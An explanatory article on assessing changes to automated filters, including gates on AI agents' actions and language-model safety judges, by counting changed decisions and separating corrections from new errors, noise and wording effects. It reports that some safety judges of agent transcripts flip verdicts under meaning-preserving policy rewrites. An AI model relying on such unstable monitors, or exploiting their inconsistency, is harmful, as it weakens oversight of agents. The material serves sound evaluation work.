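# Judging a policy change by how many decisions it alters rather than how many it fixes

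## Changed decisions and corrected decisions

Counting changed decisions is one way to assess a change to an automated filter before it takes effect. Spam filters, fraud checks, content-moderation systems and the gates that approve or stop an AI agent's actions all let some cases through and block others. The people who run them often tighten a rule, move a threshold, rewrite a language model's prompt or swap the model for a newer one. A team planning such a change usually has a log of past cases and the filter's decisions, but often has no record of which decisions were right. It can still run the logged cases through the new version and count the decisions that differ.

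The number of decisions a policy change alters measures the size of its effect. It doesn't measure whether the decisions improved, because an altered decision may correct a mistake or introduce one.

### Old decisions against new ones

A *configuration* is the combination of rules, prompt, model, threshold and any human reviewer that produces decisions. Two filters that use the same model are different configurations if they differ in threshold or in which cases they send to a person. A *flip* is a case that the old and new configurations decide differently, and the *flip rate* is the number of flips divided by the number of cases compared. A flip from allowed to blocked is a *new block*, and one from blocked to allowed is a *release*. An *unchanged decision* is a case that both configurations decide the same way, whether rightly or wrongly.

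Teams collect the second list of decisions either by running logged cases through the new configuration (*replay*) or by running it on live cases without acting on its decisions (*shadow running*). Neither method requires anyone to know which decisions are correct.

Suppose a filter has a log of 100,000 cases, 2,000 of which the old configuration blocked. On replay, the new configuration blocks 1,500 cases that the old one allowed and allows 500 that the old one blocked.

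| | New configuration allows | New configuration blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old configuration allows** | 96,500 (unchanged) | 1,500 (new blocks) | 98,000 |
| **Old configuration blocks** | 500 (releases) | 1,500 (unchanged) | 2,000 |
| **Total** | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

The two cells of 1,500 match only by coincidence. There are 2,000 flips, so the flip rate is 2%. The number of blocks rises from 2,000 to 3,000, a net change of only 1% of the log, because the releases offset a third of the new blocks. If there had also been 1,500 releases, the number of blocks would have stayed the same even though 3,000 decisions had changed.

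How large the change looks also depends on the denominator. The new configuration changes two per cent of the decisions in the log, but it lets through a quarter of what the old one blocked, and half of what it blocks was previously allowed.

The team can calculate all of these figures without knowing which configuration was right. To find that out, it needs *labels*, which are trusted records of the right decision in each case. Labels usually come from *adjudication*, in which a trusted person or panel reviews a case and records the right decision. The team can then divide the flips into *corrections*, which replace a wrong decision with a right one, and *new errors*, which do the reverse.

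| | The right decision was to block | The right decision was to allow |
|---|---|---|
| **New block** | correction | new error |
| **Release** | new error | correction |

Because the filter has only two possible decisions, every flip is either a correction or a new error. The net gain in right decisions equals the corrections minus the new errors. Unchanged decisions don't affect the net gain, because the two configurations are either both right or both wrong on those cases. They still matter for judging how good the filter is, since comparing the configurations can't reveal violations among the 96,500 cases that both allow.

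The log supplies every number in the first table and none for the second.

### Why labels are scarce

A team could in principle label the whole log instead of counting flips. Teams ordinarily don't because in many settings the true labels don't exist until a person produces them, as Bahri and Jiang (2021) explain in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*.

Reviewing randomly drawn content is inefficient because violations are rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21%. At the rate for nudity and sexual activity, a reviewer who checked 10,000 randomly drawn views would find seven or eight violations and spend the rest of the time on harmless content.

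Expert labels are also expensive. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of labellers at the image-sharing company. The people who write the policy are at the top, followed by trained specialists and lead reviewers. Ordinary reviewers and language models are at the bottom, and they label in bulk but less reliably. The specialists create and adjudicate the labels in Pinterest's reference set, which stays small because of what each label costs. Tian and colleagues also note that people and models apply the policies inconsistently because the policies are complex and ambiguous, a problem that a bigger budget would not obviously solve.

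Language models have brought part of the cost down. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that human review at Pinterest took days to weeks and allowed a study every month or quarter. A language model returns the labels within a day at roughly a twentieth of the price. But Pinterest still needs human labels, because it uses a model and prompt only after they pass a test on cases that specialists have labelled, and it still sends a random subsample to people afterwards.

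In some fields, it takes time to learn whether a decision was correct. A lender finds out whether it should have approved a loan when the borrower repays or defaults, which can take years, and it never finds out about loans it refused. A fraud team has to wait for cardholders to dispute their charges. Teams usually have to decide whether to launch the new configuration before they have these results.

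Moderators also disagree with one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million entries, ending in November 2022, from the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities. About one case in seven drew contrary decisions from at least two moderators. Automated moderators account for some of this, but a little over half of the disputed actions came from cases that only humans had handled. The rate may well be lower elsewhere, since the communities that publish their logs are mostly political and controversial.

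The newer decision of whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action or check with its user first seems no easier. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer-science students label each of 156 short scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and each chose a different label on the other 7. Pochampally uses the majority labels as a reference point but does not treat them as the truth.

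When violations are rare, raw agreement can make annotators look more consistent than they are. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators looking for scams agreed on more than 97% of posts, but their average kappa across languages was only 0.25, because most of the agreement was on posts that were plainly not scams. When the annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa over all the samples was 0.50, a moderate level of agreement.

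Labels also depend on the reviewers who make them. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

So one panel may call a flip a correction while another, reading the same rules, calls it a new error. Such disagreement is probably more common for flips than for other cases, because a modest change to a threshold or a prompt tends to move the borderline cases first. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that a model update can also overturn answers that the old model got right with high confidence.

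### From "churn" to harmful flips

Machine-learning researchers call the flip rate "churn". *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) credits the word to *Launch and Iterate* (2016), by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, and notes that Madani and colleagues had called the same quantity "disagreement" in 2004. A counterpart in medicine is the number of patients that a new test or risk model reclassifies.

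Cormier and colleagues consider a company that keeps releasing improved versions of a classifier. They define churn between two models as the expected percentage of cases on which the models predict different classes, and they call those cases "diffs". A diff is a win if the new model is right and a loss if the old one is. Sorting diffs into wins and losses requires true labels, but measuring churn does not, so a team can run both models on, say, a billion unlabelled examples and collect the diffs.

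Their worked example compares an old model with 90% accuracy to a new one with 91%. In the best case, the new model keeps every right answer of the old one and corrects a further 1% of cases. Churn, the share of decisions that change, is then 1%, and every change is a correction. In the worst case for the same one-point gain, the new model corrects 10% of cases but gets wrong 9% that the old model had right. Churn is then 19%, and a randomly chosen change is a correction with probability 10/19, or about 53%.

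Cormier and colleagues concluded that less churn is better for a fixed accuracy gain. Applying that conclusion requires knowing the accuracy gain, which a team without labels does not know. Without it, low churn may mean a precise repair or a change that does almost nothing.

Changing fewer decisions can still benefit the people affected. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose updated model is more accurate on average but refuses applicants whom the earlier model would have approved.

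Later researchers joined the truth to the count. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace the term "negative flip" to work by Yan and colleagues on computer vision and by Xie and colleagues on language, both in 2021. A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, which is to say a new error; a positive flip is a correction. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, write the two quantities in nearly the same form. In words:

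- churn = cases where old ≠ new, divided by all cases
- relevant churn = cases where old ≠ new and old = truth, divided by all cases

The second line differs from the first by one condition, and that condition is where the need for labels comes in.

Adam and colleagues also recognise a benign flip, from one wrong answer to another. This requires more than two possible responses, so a filter that only allows or blocks cannot produce one. If an agent ought to act, and its new configuration refuses where the old one asked for permission, the decision has changed but is still wrong. In such systems, the total number of flips can exceed the sum of corrections and new errors.

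Published figures under these names are not always comparable. Sheng and Lu divide negative flips by the cases the old model got right, whereas Adam and colleagues divide by all cases. If the old model is right on 600 cases out of 1,000 and the new model gets 30 of those wrong, the rate is 5% by Sheng and Lu's definition and 3% by Adam and colleagues'. The meaning of "churn" also varies. Bahri and Jiang use it for disagreement between two training runs of the same model on the same data, and Adam and colleagues at one point use "predictive churn" for harmful flips alone.

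Counting improvements and regressions separately can give a very different picture of an update than the net change does. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two successive versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight language models, 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. The newer version did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, so performance changed on 28% of the questions for a net improvement on 52. Both models are small, with seven to eight billion parameters, and the proportions could differ for larger ones.

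A comparison without reference labels cannot distinguish corrected decisions from merely changed ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), two models judged posts from the social network Bluesky under progressively more detailed policy instructions. Their decisions about whether to flag a post stayed largely stable as the detail increased, and one model, gemma4, changed its more specific labels less than the other, qwen3.5. The paper cites this pattern as support for moderating by written instructions. The stability shows that longer instructions did not make the models' decisions erratic, but it does not show whether the labels gemma4 kept were correct.

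## How the count is produced, and how much of it is noise

How a team produces the two lists of decisions affects what the flips mean. If either configuration includes a language model, some decisions will probably flip even when nobody has changed anything.

### Replaying a log

A team starts a replay by choosing either every case from a recent period or, if rerunning them all is impractical, a sample. A plain random sample may contain few blocked cases. For example, a sample of 5,000 from the 100,000-case log described above would contain only about 100 of the 2,000 blocked cases and 25 of the 500 releases. The team could instead replay all 2,000 blocked cases and one in twenty of the 98,000 allowed ones. If it found 75 new blocks among those 4,900 allowed cases, it would multiply by twenty to estimate 1,500 in the whole log.

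The team then restores each case's inputs to what they were when the filter first decided the case. For example, if a fraud rule uses account age, an account that was two days old at the time of a purchase may be a year old by the time of the replay, and using its current age could cause a flip unrelated to the new configuration. For the same reason, the team keeps fixed every part of the configuration that it doesn't plan to change.

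The log isn't always a good record of what the old configuration does. A reviewer may have overturned some decisions on appeal, and an earlier version of the model may have made others. Rerunning the old configuration alongside the new one avoids this problem.

The team runs the new configuration and compares its decision on each case with the old configuration's. In some cases the model will time out or return something unreadable. A working filter has a fallback for these cases, usually to allow or block them, and that fallback is the decision to record. How the team counts these cases can change the result a great deal. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether language models that judge the safety of AI agents change their verdicts when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, gave no readable verdict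 under the reworded policy in 153 of 735 comparisons. The estimated effect of rewording was 7.6% of verdicts when the researchers excluded those comparisons, and 26.6% when they counted each one as a changed verdict.

A useful replay report counts new blocks and new releases separately, breaks them down by type of case, and lists the individual flips for review. If the configurations produce scores, the team should keep them, since they show how close each flip was to the threshold.

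### Shadow running

In shadow running, both configurations receive each live case at the same time, so the cases are current and the team doesn't have to reconstruct any inputs. But the team has to wait for enough cases to arrive and pay to run two configurations.

Some commercial products have this built in. Microsoft's Entra identity service has a report-only mode, which evaluates a new access policy at each sign-in and logs the result without enforcing it. Amazon's web application firewall lets administrators set a rule to count matching requests instead of blocking them. The number of matches can exceed the number of flips, because another rule may already block some of the same requests.

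### When a block changes what happens next

People react to a block, but replay treats the logged cases as if they would have arrived whatever the filter decided. A spammer whose message is blocked may send five variations of it, and none of these will be in a log from a period when the filter allowed the original.

The problem is worse for AI agents, because each action depends on the ones before it. Suppose a log contains ten consecutive actions by an agent, all allowed, and a replay under the new configuration blocks the third, sixth and eighth. The replay counts three new blocks. But the third action downloads a software package that the later actions may need. In live use, the agent might have stopped after that block, asked its user, or tried another approach, and might never have attempted the sixth and eighth actions. Only the first flip in the sequence occurs in a situation that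 both configurations would have faced. A team can allow for this by reporting the number of sessions with at least one flip beside the total number of flips.

Shadow running has the same weakness, since the old configuration's decisions still determine what people and agents do next.

A replay can show a large gain without settling whether to launch. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, replayed logged advertising auctions with higher minimum prices. The best pricing rule raised revenue by 47.7% in the replay, and by 43.9% on auctions from a later period. Both figures depend on the assumption that advertisers would have bid exactly as before. In a live market, higher prices in early auctions could use up advertisers' budgets and weaken bidding in later ones. Shekhar and Howard's procedure led them to recommend a live test, but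 they note that several simpler ways of reading the same evidence would have led to a recommendation to launch immediately. They propose following the replay with shadow logging and then a switchback experiment, in which the market alternates between the old and new rules over successive periods.

### How thresholds make flips

Many filters give each case a score and compare it with a threshold. Changing only the threshold flips decisions in one direction. For example, if a filter lowers its blocking threshold from 0.90 to 0.85, it newly blocks the cases that score at least 0.85 but below 0.90, and releases none. Replacing the model while keeping the threshold changes the scores, so cases can cross the threshold in both directions.

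Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, measured these crossings in image classifiers by replacing full-size neural networks with pruned ones, which have many of their connections removed but can reach about the same accuracy. A gate accepted a prediction automatically if the model's confidence in its top label reached a threshold, and otherwise sent the image to review. Kim set the threshold so that the full-size network would send about 10% of images to review, then used the same threshold for the pruned one.

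When a pruned network's accuracy was within three percentage points of the original's, roughly 7% to 10% of the accept-or-review decisions changed. In one comparison, a network with 80% of its prunable weights removed was 94.39% accurate, against 94.53% for the original. It labeled 4.8% of the images differently, but 8.5% of the accept-or-review decisions changed. In another, the pruned network was slightly more accurate than the original, and 9.7% of the decisions still changed.

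These are big changes for a gate that reviews only a tenth of its cases. If the pruned network in the first comparison also sent 10% of images to review, a flip rate of 8.5% would mean that over two-fifths of the images in its review queue were not in the old queue. Kim doesn't attribute all of this to pruning. Bahri and Jiang found churn between training runs of one model, so retraining the same full-size network from a different random start would probably have changed many of the scores too.

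Kim also proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label, and therefore have the same accuracy, but differ on any share of accept-or-review decisions from 0 to 100%. If the inputs vary continuously, such a counterpart exists for any classifier with K possible labels and any confidence threshold between 1/K and 1. With a finite set of n distinct cases, the share can be any multiple of 1/n in that range.

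The proof constructs the second classifier by choosing the inputs whose decisions should change, then giving the original top label a confidence above or below the threshold, whichever produces the desired decision. The remaining probability is divided equally among the other labels, so the top label stays on top as long as its confidence is above 1/K.

Here is a small case with two labels and a threshold of 0.80:

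| Label from both models | Old confidence | New confidence | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 0.97 | 0.78 | accept | review |
| harmful | 0.83 | 0.79 | accept | review |
| harmless | 0.81 | 0.84 | accept | accept |
| harmful | 0.76 | 0.82 | review | accept |
| harmless | 0.62 | 0.64 | review | review |

Three of the five decisions change although none of the labels does. Moving all five confidences across 0.80 would change every decision.

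The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't predict what a typical replacement will do. It also doesn't apply when the label is itself the decision. If a filter blocks everything its model labels a violation, no decision flips when the old and new models assign the same labels. If the filter blocks only when the probability of a violation is at least 0.90, a decision can flip without a change of label, but only in cases that both models label violations.

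A second result in the same paper explains where the flips come from. For any distance ε:

flip rate ≤ (share of cases whose old score is within ε of the threshold) + (share of cases whose score moves by more than ε)

If 6% of cases scored within 0.02 of the threshold, and the new model moved 1% of scores by more than 0.02, at most 7% of decisions could change. When the shifts are small, the flip rate is roughly the density of cases at the threshold multiplied by the average size of the shift there. A slight change to the model therefore flips many decisions when many cases score near the threshold.

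### The same configuration, run twice

Unlike a fixed list of rules, a language model may decide the same case differently from one run to the next. The *repeat-run flip rate* measures how often this happens when the configuration stays the same. It is the share of pairs of runs that disagree on a case, averaged over all cases. For example, ten runs make 45 pairs. If the filter blocks a case seven times and allows it three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, or 47%.

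Ayyagari (2026) used this definition in *Pinned and Still Unstable* to study language-model judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. For each of the 500 prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. It repeated each of these 5,000 comparisons ten times. Ayyagari set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. The judge was also "pinned", meaning the cloud service reported the same version throughout.

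On average, two runs disagreed on 4.94% of the comparisons. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of them. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The share of comparisons that get different verdicts across runs tends to rise with the number of runs, so it can't be compared directly between studies with different numbers of runs. The average disagreement between pairs of runs doesn't have this problem.

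The rate depended heavily on the judge. On the same benchmark, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud servers batch and route requests, but did not test this. The true rates may be higher, because the service could have returned some stored answers instead of running the model again.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the noise, though not always by much. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering it from 1 to 0 cut the repeat-run flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The test used just 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's results still varied between runs on seven of them at temperature 0.

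*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine newer models with plain repeats, random strings added to the prompt, and changes in the order of two arguments. The models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts, averaged over the three tests. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates are probably higher than the same models' rates on ordinary cases. Arena-Hard comparisons may also be closer calls than most of a spam filter's traffic, so a team needs to measure the rate on its own cases.

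Stable totals do not show that individual decisions are stable. In Ayyagari's study, no model's overall win or loss against the reference changed between runs under any judge. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran content-moderation systems five times each and called the variation between runs negligible because the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. If decisions vary independently, a 5% flip rate between runs on one of its test sets, which had 1,400 prompts, would give a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. About 70 decisions would differ between two runs, but most of the gains and losses in accuracy would cancel out.

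A team can measure noise alongside a real comparison by running the old and new configurations twice each on the same cases, with stored answers turned off. This gives one comparison within each configuration, which measures noise, and four between them. All the runs should take place in the same period, since a provider may update a model without changing its name. Weng and colleagues found a repeat-run flip rate of 1.1% for Gemini-3-Flash in their main experiment and 4.8% when they collected new runs later.

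### Flips caused by wording

Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't show how sensitive the model is to the prompt's exact wording. This matters when a team edits a written policy, because the edit changes the wording as well as the rule.

Weng and colleagues isolated the effect of wording. They gave each judge a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. They rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerated. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times at temperature 0, and subtracted the rate at which verdicts flipped between those runs from the rate at which they flipped under each rewrite.

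| Judge | Repeat-run flip rate | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Adding the first two columns gives similar totals for GPT-5.4-mini (7.9%) and Gemini-3-Flash (8.7%). But GPT-5.4-mini flipped nearly as often when the prompt stayed the same, whereas Gemini-3-Flash rarely did. A team that saw only the totals would wrongly think that rewording affected the two models about equally.

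The ranking also depends on the policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini became the judge most sensitive to rewording, at 6.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least sensitive, at 0.5%.

The study also separated clear records from ambiguous ones, using a dataset in which each record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. A record was clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. Under rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning, between 18% and 43% of each judge's flips were on clear records. For example, both human labels were "safe" for an agent that republished a public-health article. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe in all three runs of the original prompt, but changed its verdict to unsafe when the researchers substituted synonyms or moved the exceptions.

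The 18–43% of flips that fell on clear records includes flips that would have happened on a plain rerun. GPT-5.6-sol had no extra flips from equivalent rewrites, yet 31% of its flips were on clear records. The share also depends on the mix of cases. Ambiguous records make up about a tenth of the dataset, but the researchers sampled them at a much higher rate to compare the two groups. With the natural mix, clear records would probably account for more of the flips. The extra flip rate within each group is better evidence that these judges' sensitivity to wording wasn't confined to ambiguous records. It was 2.7% on clear records and 3.8% on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

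Unlike rerun noise, flips caused by wording can persist after launch, because the new wording stays in the prompt. Those decisions have changed, even if nobody intended them to. A team can estimate how common these flips are by replaying the cases with a paraphrase of the old policy. If the paraphrase flips 4% of cases and the planned policy flips 5%, the flip rate alone is weak evidence that the new rule is having its intended effect.

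### Why the noise can't simply be subtracted

It is tempting to treat a flip rate of 5% and a repeat-run flip rate of 3% as 2% of cases that really changed. The arithmetic doesn't work that way. Suppose the old configuration blocks a certain case with probability p, the new one blocks it with probability q, and the runs are independent. Then:

- chance that the old and new decisions differ = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
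- chance that two runs of the old configuration differ = 2p(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to four cases. Its last column subtracts the average of the two configurations' repeat-run rates instead of only the old configuration's rate.

| Old blocks | New blocks | Old and new differ | Two old runs differ | Flip rate minus old rate | Flip rate minus average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
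| 20% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25 points |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 25 points |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 48% | −8 points | 16 points |

Subtracting the old rate gives zero both for a case that hasn't changed and for one that has gone from blocked half the time to always blocked. The result is negative in the last row, where the new configuration has stopped blocking the case altogether. This happens because the new configuration is steadier than the old one, so the subtraction removes some noise that the comparison never contained.

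Weng and colleagues correctly prove that their method gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two rates, but this difference can be negative, so it isn't the share of verdicts that rewording changed. On one of their datasets, the result for GPT-5.4-mini was −2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0% to −0.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the negative value. Weng and colleagues also use the majority verdict of the three original runs as the reference for each record. A single new run disagrees with a majority less often than with another single run, so comparing those two rates of disagreement would push the difference further down.

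Subtracting the average of the two repeat-run rates works better. For each case, the result is (p − q)², which is never negative and is zero only when the blocking probability hasn't changed. Squaring shrinks small shifts much more than large ones, so the corrected figure is still not a count of changed cases. Averaged over all cases, the absolute change in blocking probability is at least the corrected figure and at most the raw flip rate. Suppose that in the 100,000-case log, where the flip rate is 2%, two runs of the old configuration differ on 1.2% of cases and two runs of the new one differ on 1.0%. The corrected figure is 2% − 1.1% = 0.9%, so the average change is between 0.9 and 2 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

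With more runs, the team can estimate p and q for each case and see where the changes are. It can also take a majority vote for each configuration and compare the votes, which removes much of the noise when the filter usually makes the same decision on a case. If a filter blocks a case 20% of the time, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree only 11% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a case that the filter blocks half the time, because the majorities are just as evenly split. In Ayyagari's study, about half of the comparisons on which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent answers were split 7–3 or closer.

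If the live filter will call the model only once per case, comparing five-run votes understates how often people will see a different decision. The team could instead use the five-run vote in the live filter, at about five times the running cost.

Rerunning only the cases that flipped takes fewer runs than rerunning every case, and it shows which flips recur, but it can't find changes the first comparison missed. If the old configuration always allows a group of cases and the new one blocks each half the time, a single replay will list only about half of them as flips. The team would have to rerun the unchanged cases as well to find the rest.

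## What the count can show without labels

From the two lists of decisions alone, a team can work out how far accuracy could have moved, but not in which direction.

### How far accuracy can move

For a filter that only allows or blocks:

- change in accuracy = (corrections − new errors) / all cases
- flip rate = (corrections + new errors) / all cases

A flip rate of d limits the change in accuracy to between −d, when every flip is a new error, and +d, when every flip is a correction. If a share p of the flips are corrections, then:

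change in accuracy = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

The policy change flipped 2% of the decisions in the 100,000-case log, so it could change accuracy by anywhere from −2 to +2 percentage points. Accuracy would rise by 1 point if 75% of the flips were corrections, stay the same at 50%, and fall by 0.4 points at 40%.

Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose the team knows from a separate survey that at most 1,200 cases in the log violate the policy. The new configuration blocks 1,500 cases that were previously allowed, so at least 300 of those blocks must be new errors. In the best case, the other 1,200 new blocks and all 500 releases are corrections, and accuracy rises by (1,700 − 300) / 100,000 = 1.4 points. The worst case is still −2 points, because all the newly blocked cases could be harmless and all the released cases could be violations.

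The same identity can be written in terms of violations caught:

change in accuracy = (2 × extra violations caught − extra blocks) / all cases

The new configuration makes 1,000 more blocks than the old one, so it is more accurate only if it catches over 500 more violations.

Two models' error rates also limit their flip rate, which is at least the difference between the error rates and at most their sum. In Cormier and colleagues' example, models with 90% and 91% accuracy can therefore have a flip rate anywhere from 1% to 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* proves the upper limit. In its experiments, separately trained versions of the same image classifier were each about 91.7% accurate. Two such models could disagree on anywhere from none to about 17% of the images, and they actually disagreed on about 8%.

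When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, it can flip from one wrong answer to another. These benign flips raise the flip rate without affecting accuracy, and they can be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time and different ones about 40%. At that rate, if two models were both wrong on 20% of questions, these disagreements would add about 8 percentage points to the flip rate.

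### What the raw count is good for

Some practical questions depend on how many decisions change, whether or not the changes are right. If a person reviews every block, the new configuration in the example adds 1,000 reviews. If users can appeal, the 1,500 newly blocked cases could lead to appeals. The flip count also indicates how much disruption users will face.

The count can also reveal bugs. If a team rewrites its code without meaning to change any decision, it should see no more flips than repeat runs of the old code produce. If it only lowers a blocking threshold, any item that goes from blocked to allowed means that something else has changed or that the scores are noisy. A cluster of flips in one language may come from a broken translation step. Because the team knows what pattern to expect, it can investigate any departure without labels.

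Disagreement between models can indicate which decisions an update might change before the update exists. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared models that were about equally accurate on the same task. The cases on which those models disagreed often included most of the cases whose predictions changed when the researchers updated the model with new data.

A tiny flip rate limits how much accuracy can have risen or fallen. If only 10 decisions in the 100,000-case log changed, accuracy could not have moved by more than 0.01 percentage points. This is reassuring if the change was meant to have no effect, but disappointing if it was meant to repair a filter with a 3% error rate. A low flip rate does not limit the damage in the same way, since one wrongly released case could do more harm than the other nine combined. The limit on accuracy also applies only to the cases compared. If a team replays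 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement can prove that errors exist. In a two-way filter, one of the two configurations is wrong on every flip, so their error rates add up to at least the flip rate. With 2,000 flips, at least one configuration made 1,000 or more errors. If the team requires both error rates to be below 0.5%, a flip rate of 2% proves that at least one configuration fails, though not which one. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) builds a formal alarm on this kind of reasoning.

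Complete agreement between two experts proves nothing comparable, because both could be right about everything or wrong about everything (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*). The paper counts the combinations of right and wrong answers that fit the observed totals. For a classifier that sorts ten items into two groups, there are 286 possible results before anyone sees its answers. Once it has put four items in one group and six in the other, only 35 remain, but these still range from no right answers to ten.

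The method can prove more when there are two graders and a minimum standard for each label. In one example, GPT-4 and the creators of a chatbot benchmark each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 called 3 ties and the creators called 10. From the totals alone, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that at least one grader must have scored about 46% or less on at least one of the three labels. A team that required 50% on every label would have known that at least one grader had missed the standard. Measured against human experts, GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties, and according to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), the creators were right on 25% of the pairs in which the experts preferred the first answer.

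Known relations between categories can also expose errors. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used such rules to estimate each classifier's accuracy, coming within a few percent of the true figure on four datasets. The method also assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. A group of classifiers that is usually right produces the same pattern of agreement as one that is usually wrong, so without logical rules to distinguish the two, the method also needed most of the classifiers to do better than chance.

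Another kind of alarm is meant to detect when a model gets worse as its inputs change. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) generate many variants of a model by resampling its final layer. They repeatedly measure how often the most divergent variant disagrees with the model on data like the training data, which gives a normal range. The alarm goes off if disagreement on recent cases is higher than nearly all of those measurements.

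Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The patient data drifted over several years, but the model lost little accuracy. They report that their system did not flag this harmless drift, while methods that measure only changes in the inputs flagged it heavily. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell and the system raised more alarms.

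The theory behind the alarm is weaker than these results. It assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, that the probability of any event shifts by at most κ, and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error rate allowed on the original data. The last two conditions can't both hold for any actual shift, because disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The proof therefore doesn't show that a rise in disagreement means a loss of accuracy, and the evidence for that link is experimental.

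A policy change also violates the first assumption, because new rules change which decisions are right. The method does not yet work for classifiers made by prompting a language model.

### Estimates that assume independent errors

Medical researchers often have to assess tests for a disease that no test detects perfectly. They use *latent-class models*, which treat each patient's true condition as unknown and find the accuracy figures that best explain how often the tests agree. Evans (2022) adapted the approach to classifiers in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*.

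With two classifiers and one dataset, the model has five unknowns: the share of cases that are violations (π), the share of violations that each classifier blocks (its *sensitivity*, Se), and the share of harmless cases that each allows (its *specificity*, Sp). The chance that both block a case is:

π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

Multiplying the two sensitivities is correct only if the classifiers' errors are independent. Among true violations, one classifier missing a case must not make the other more likely to miss it. The same must hold for wrongful blocks among harmless cases.

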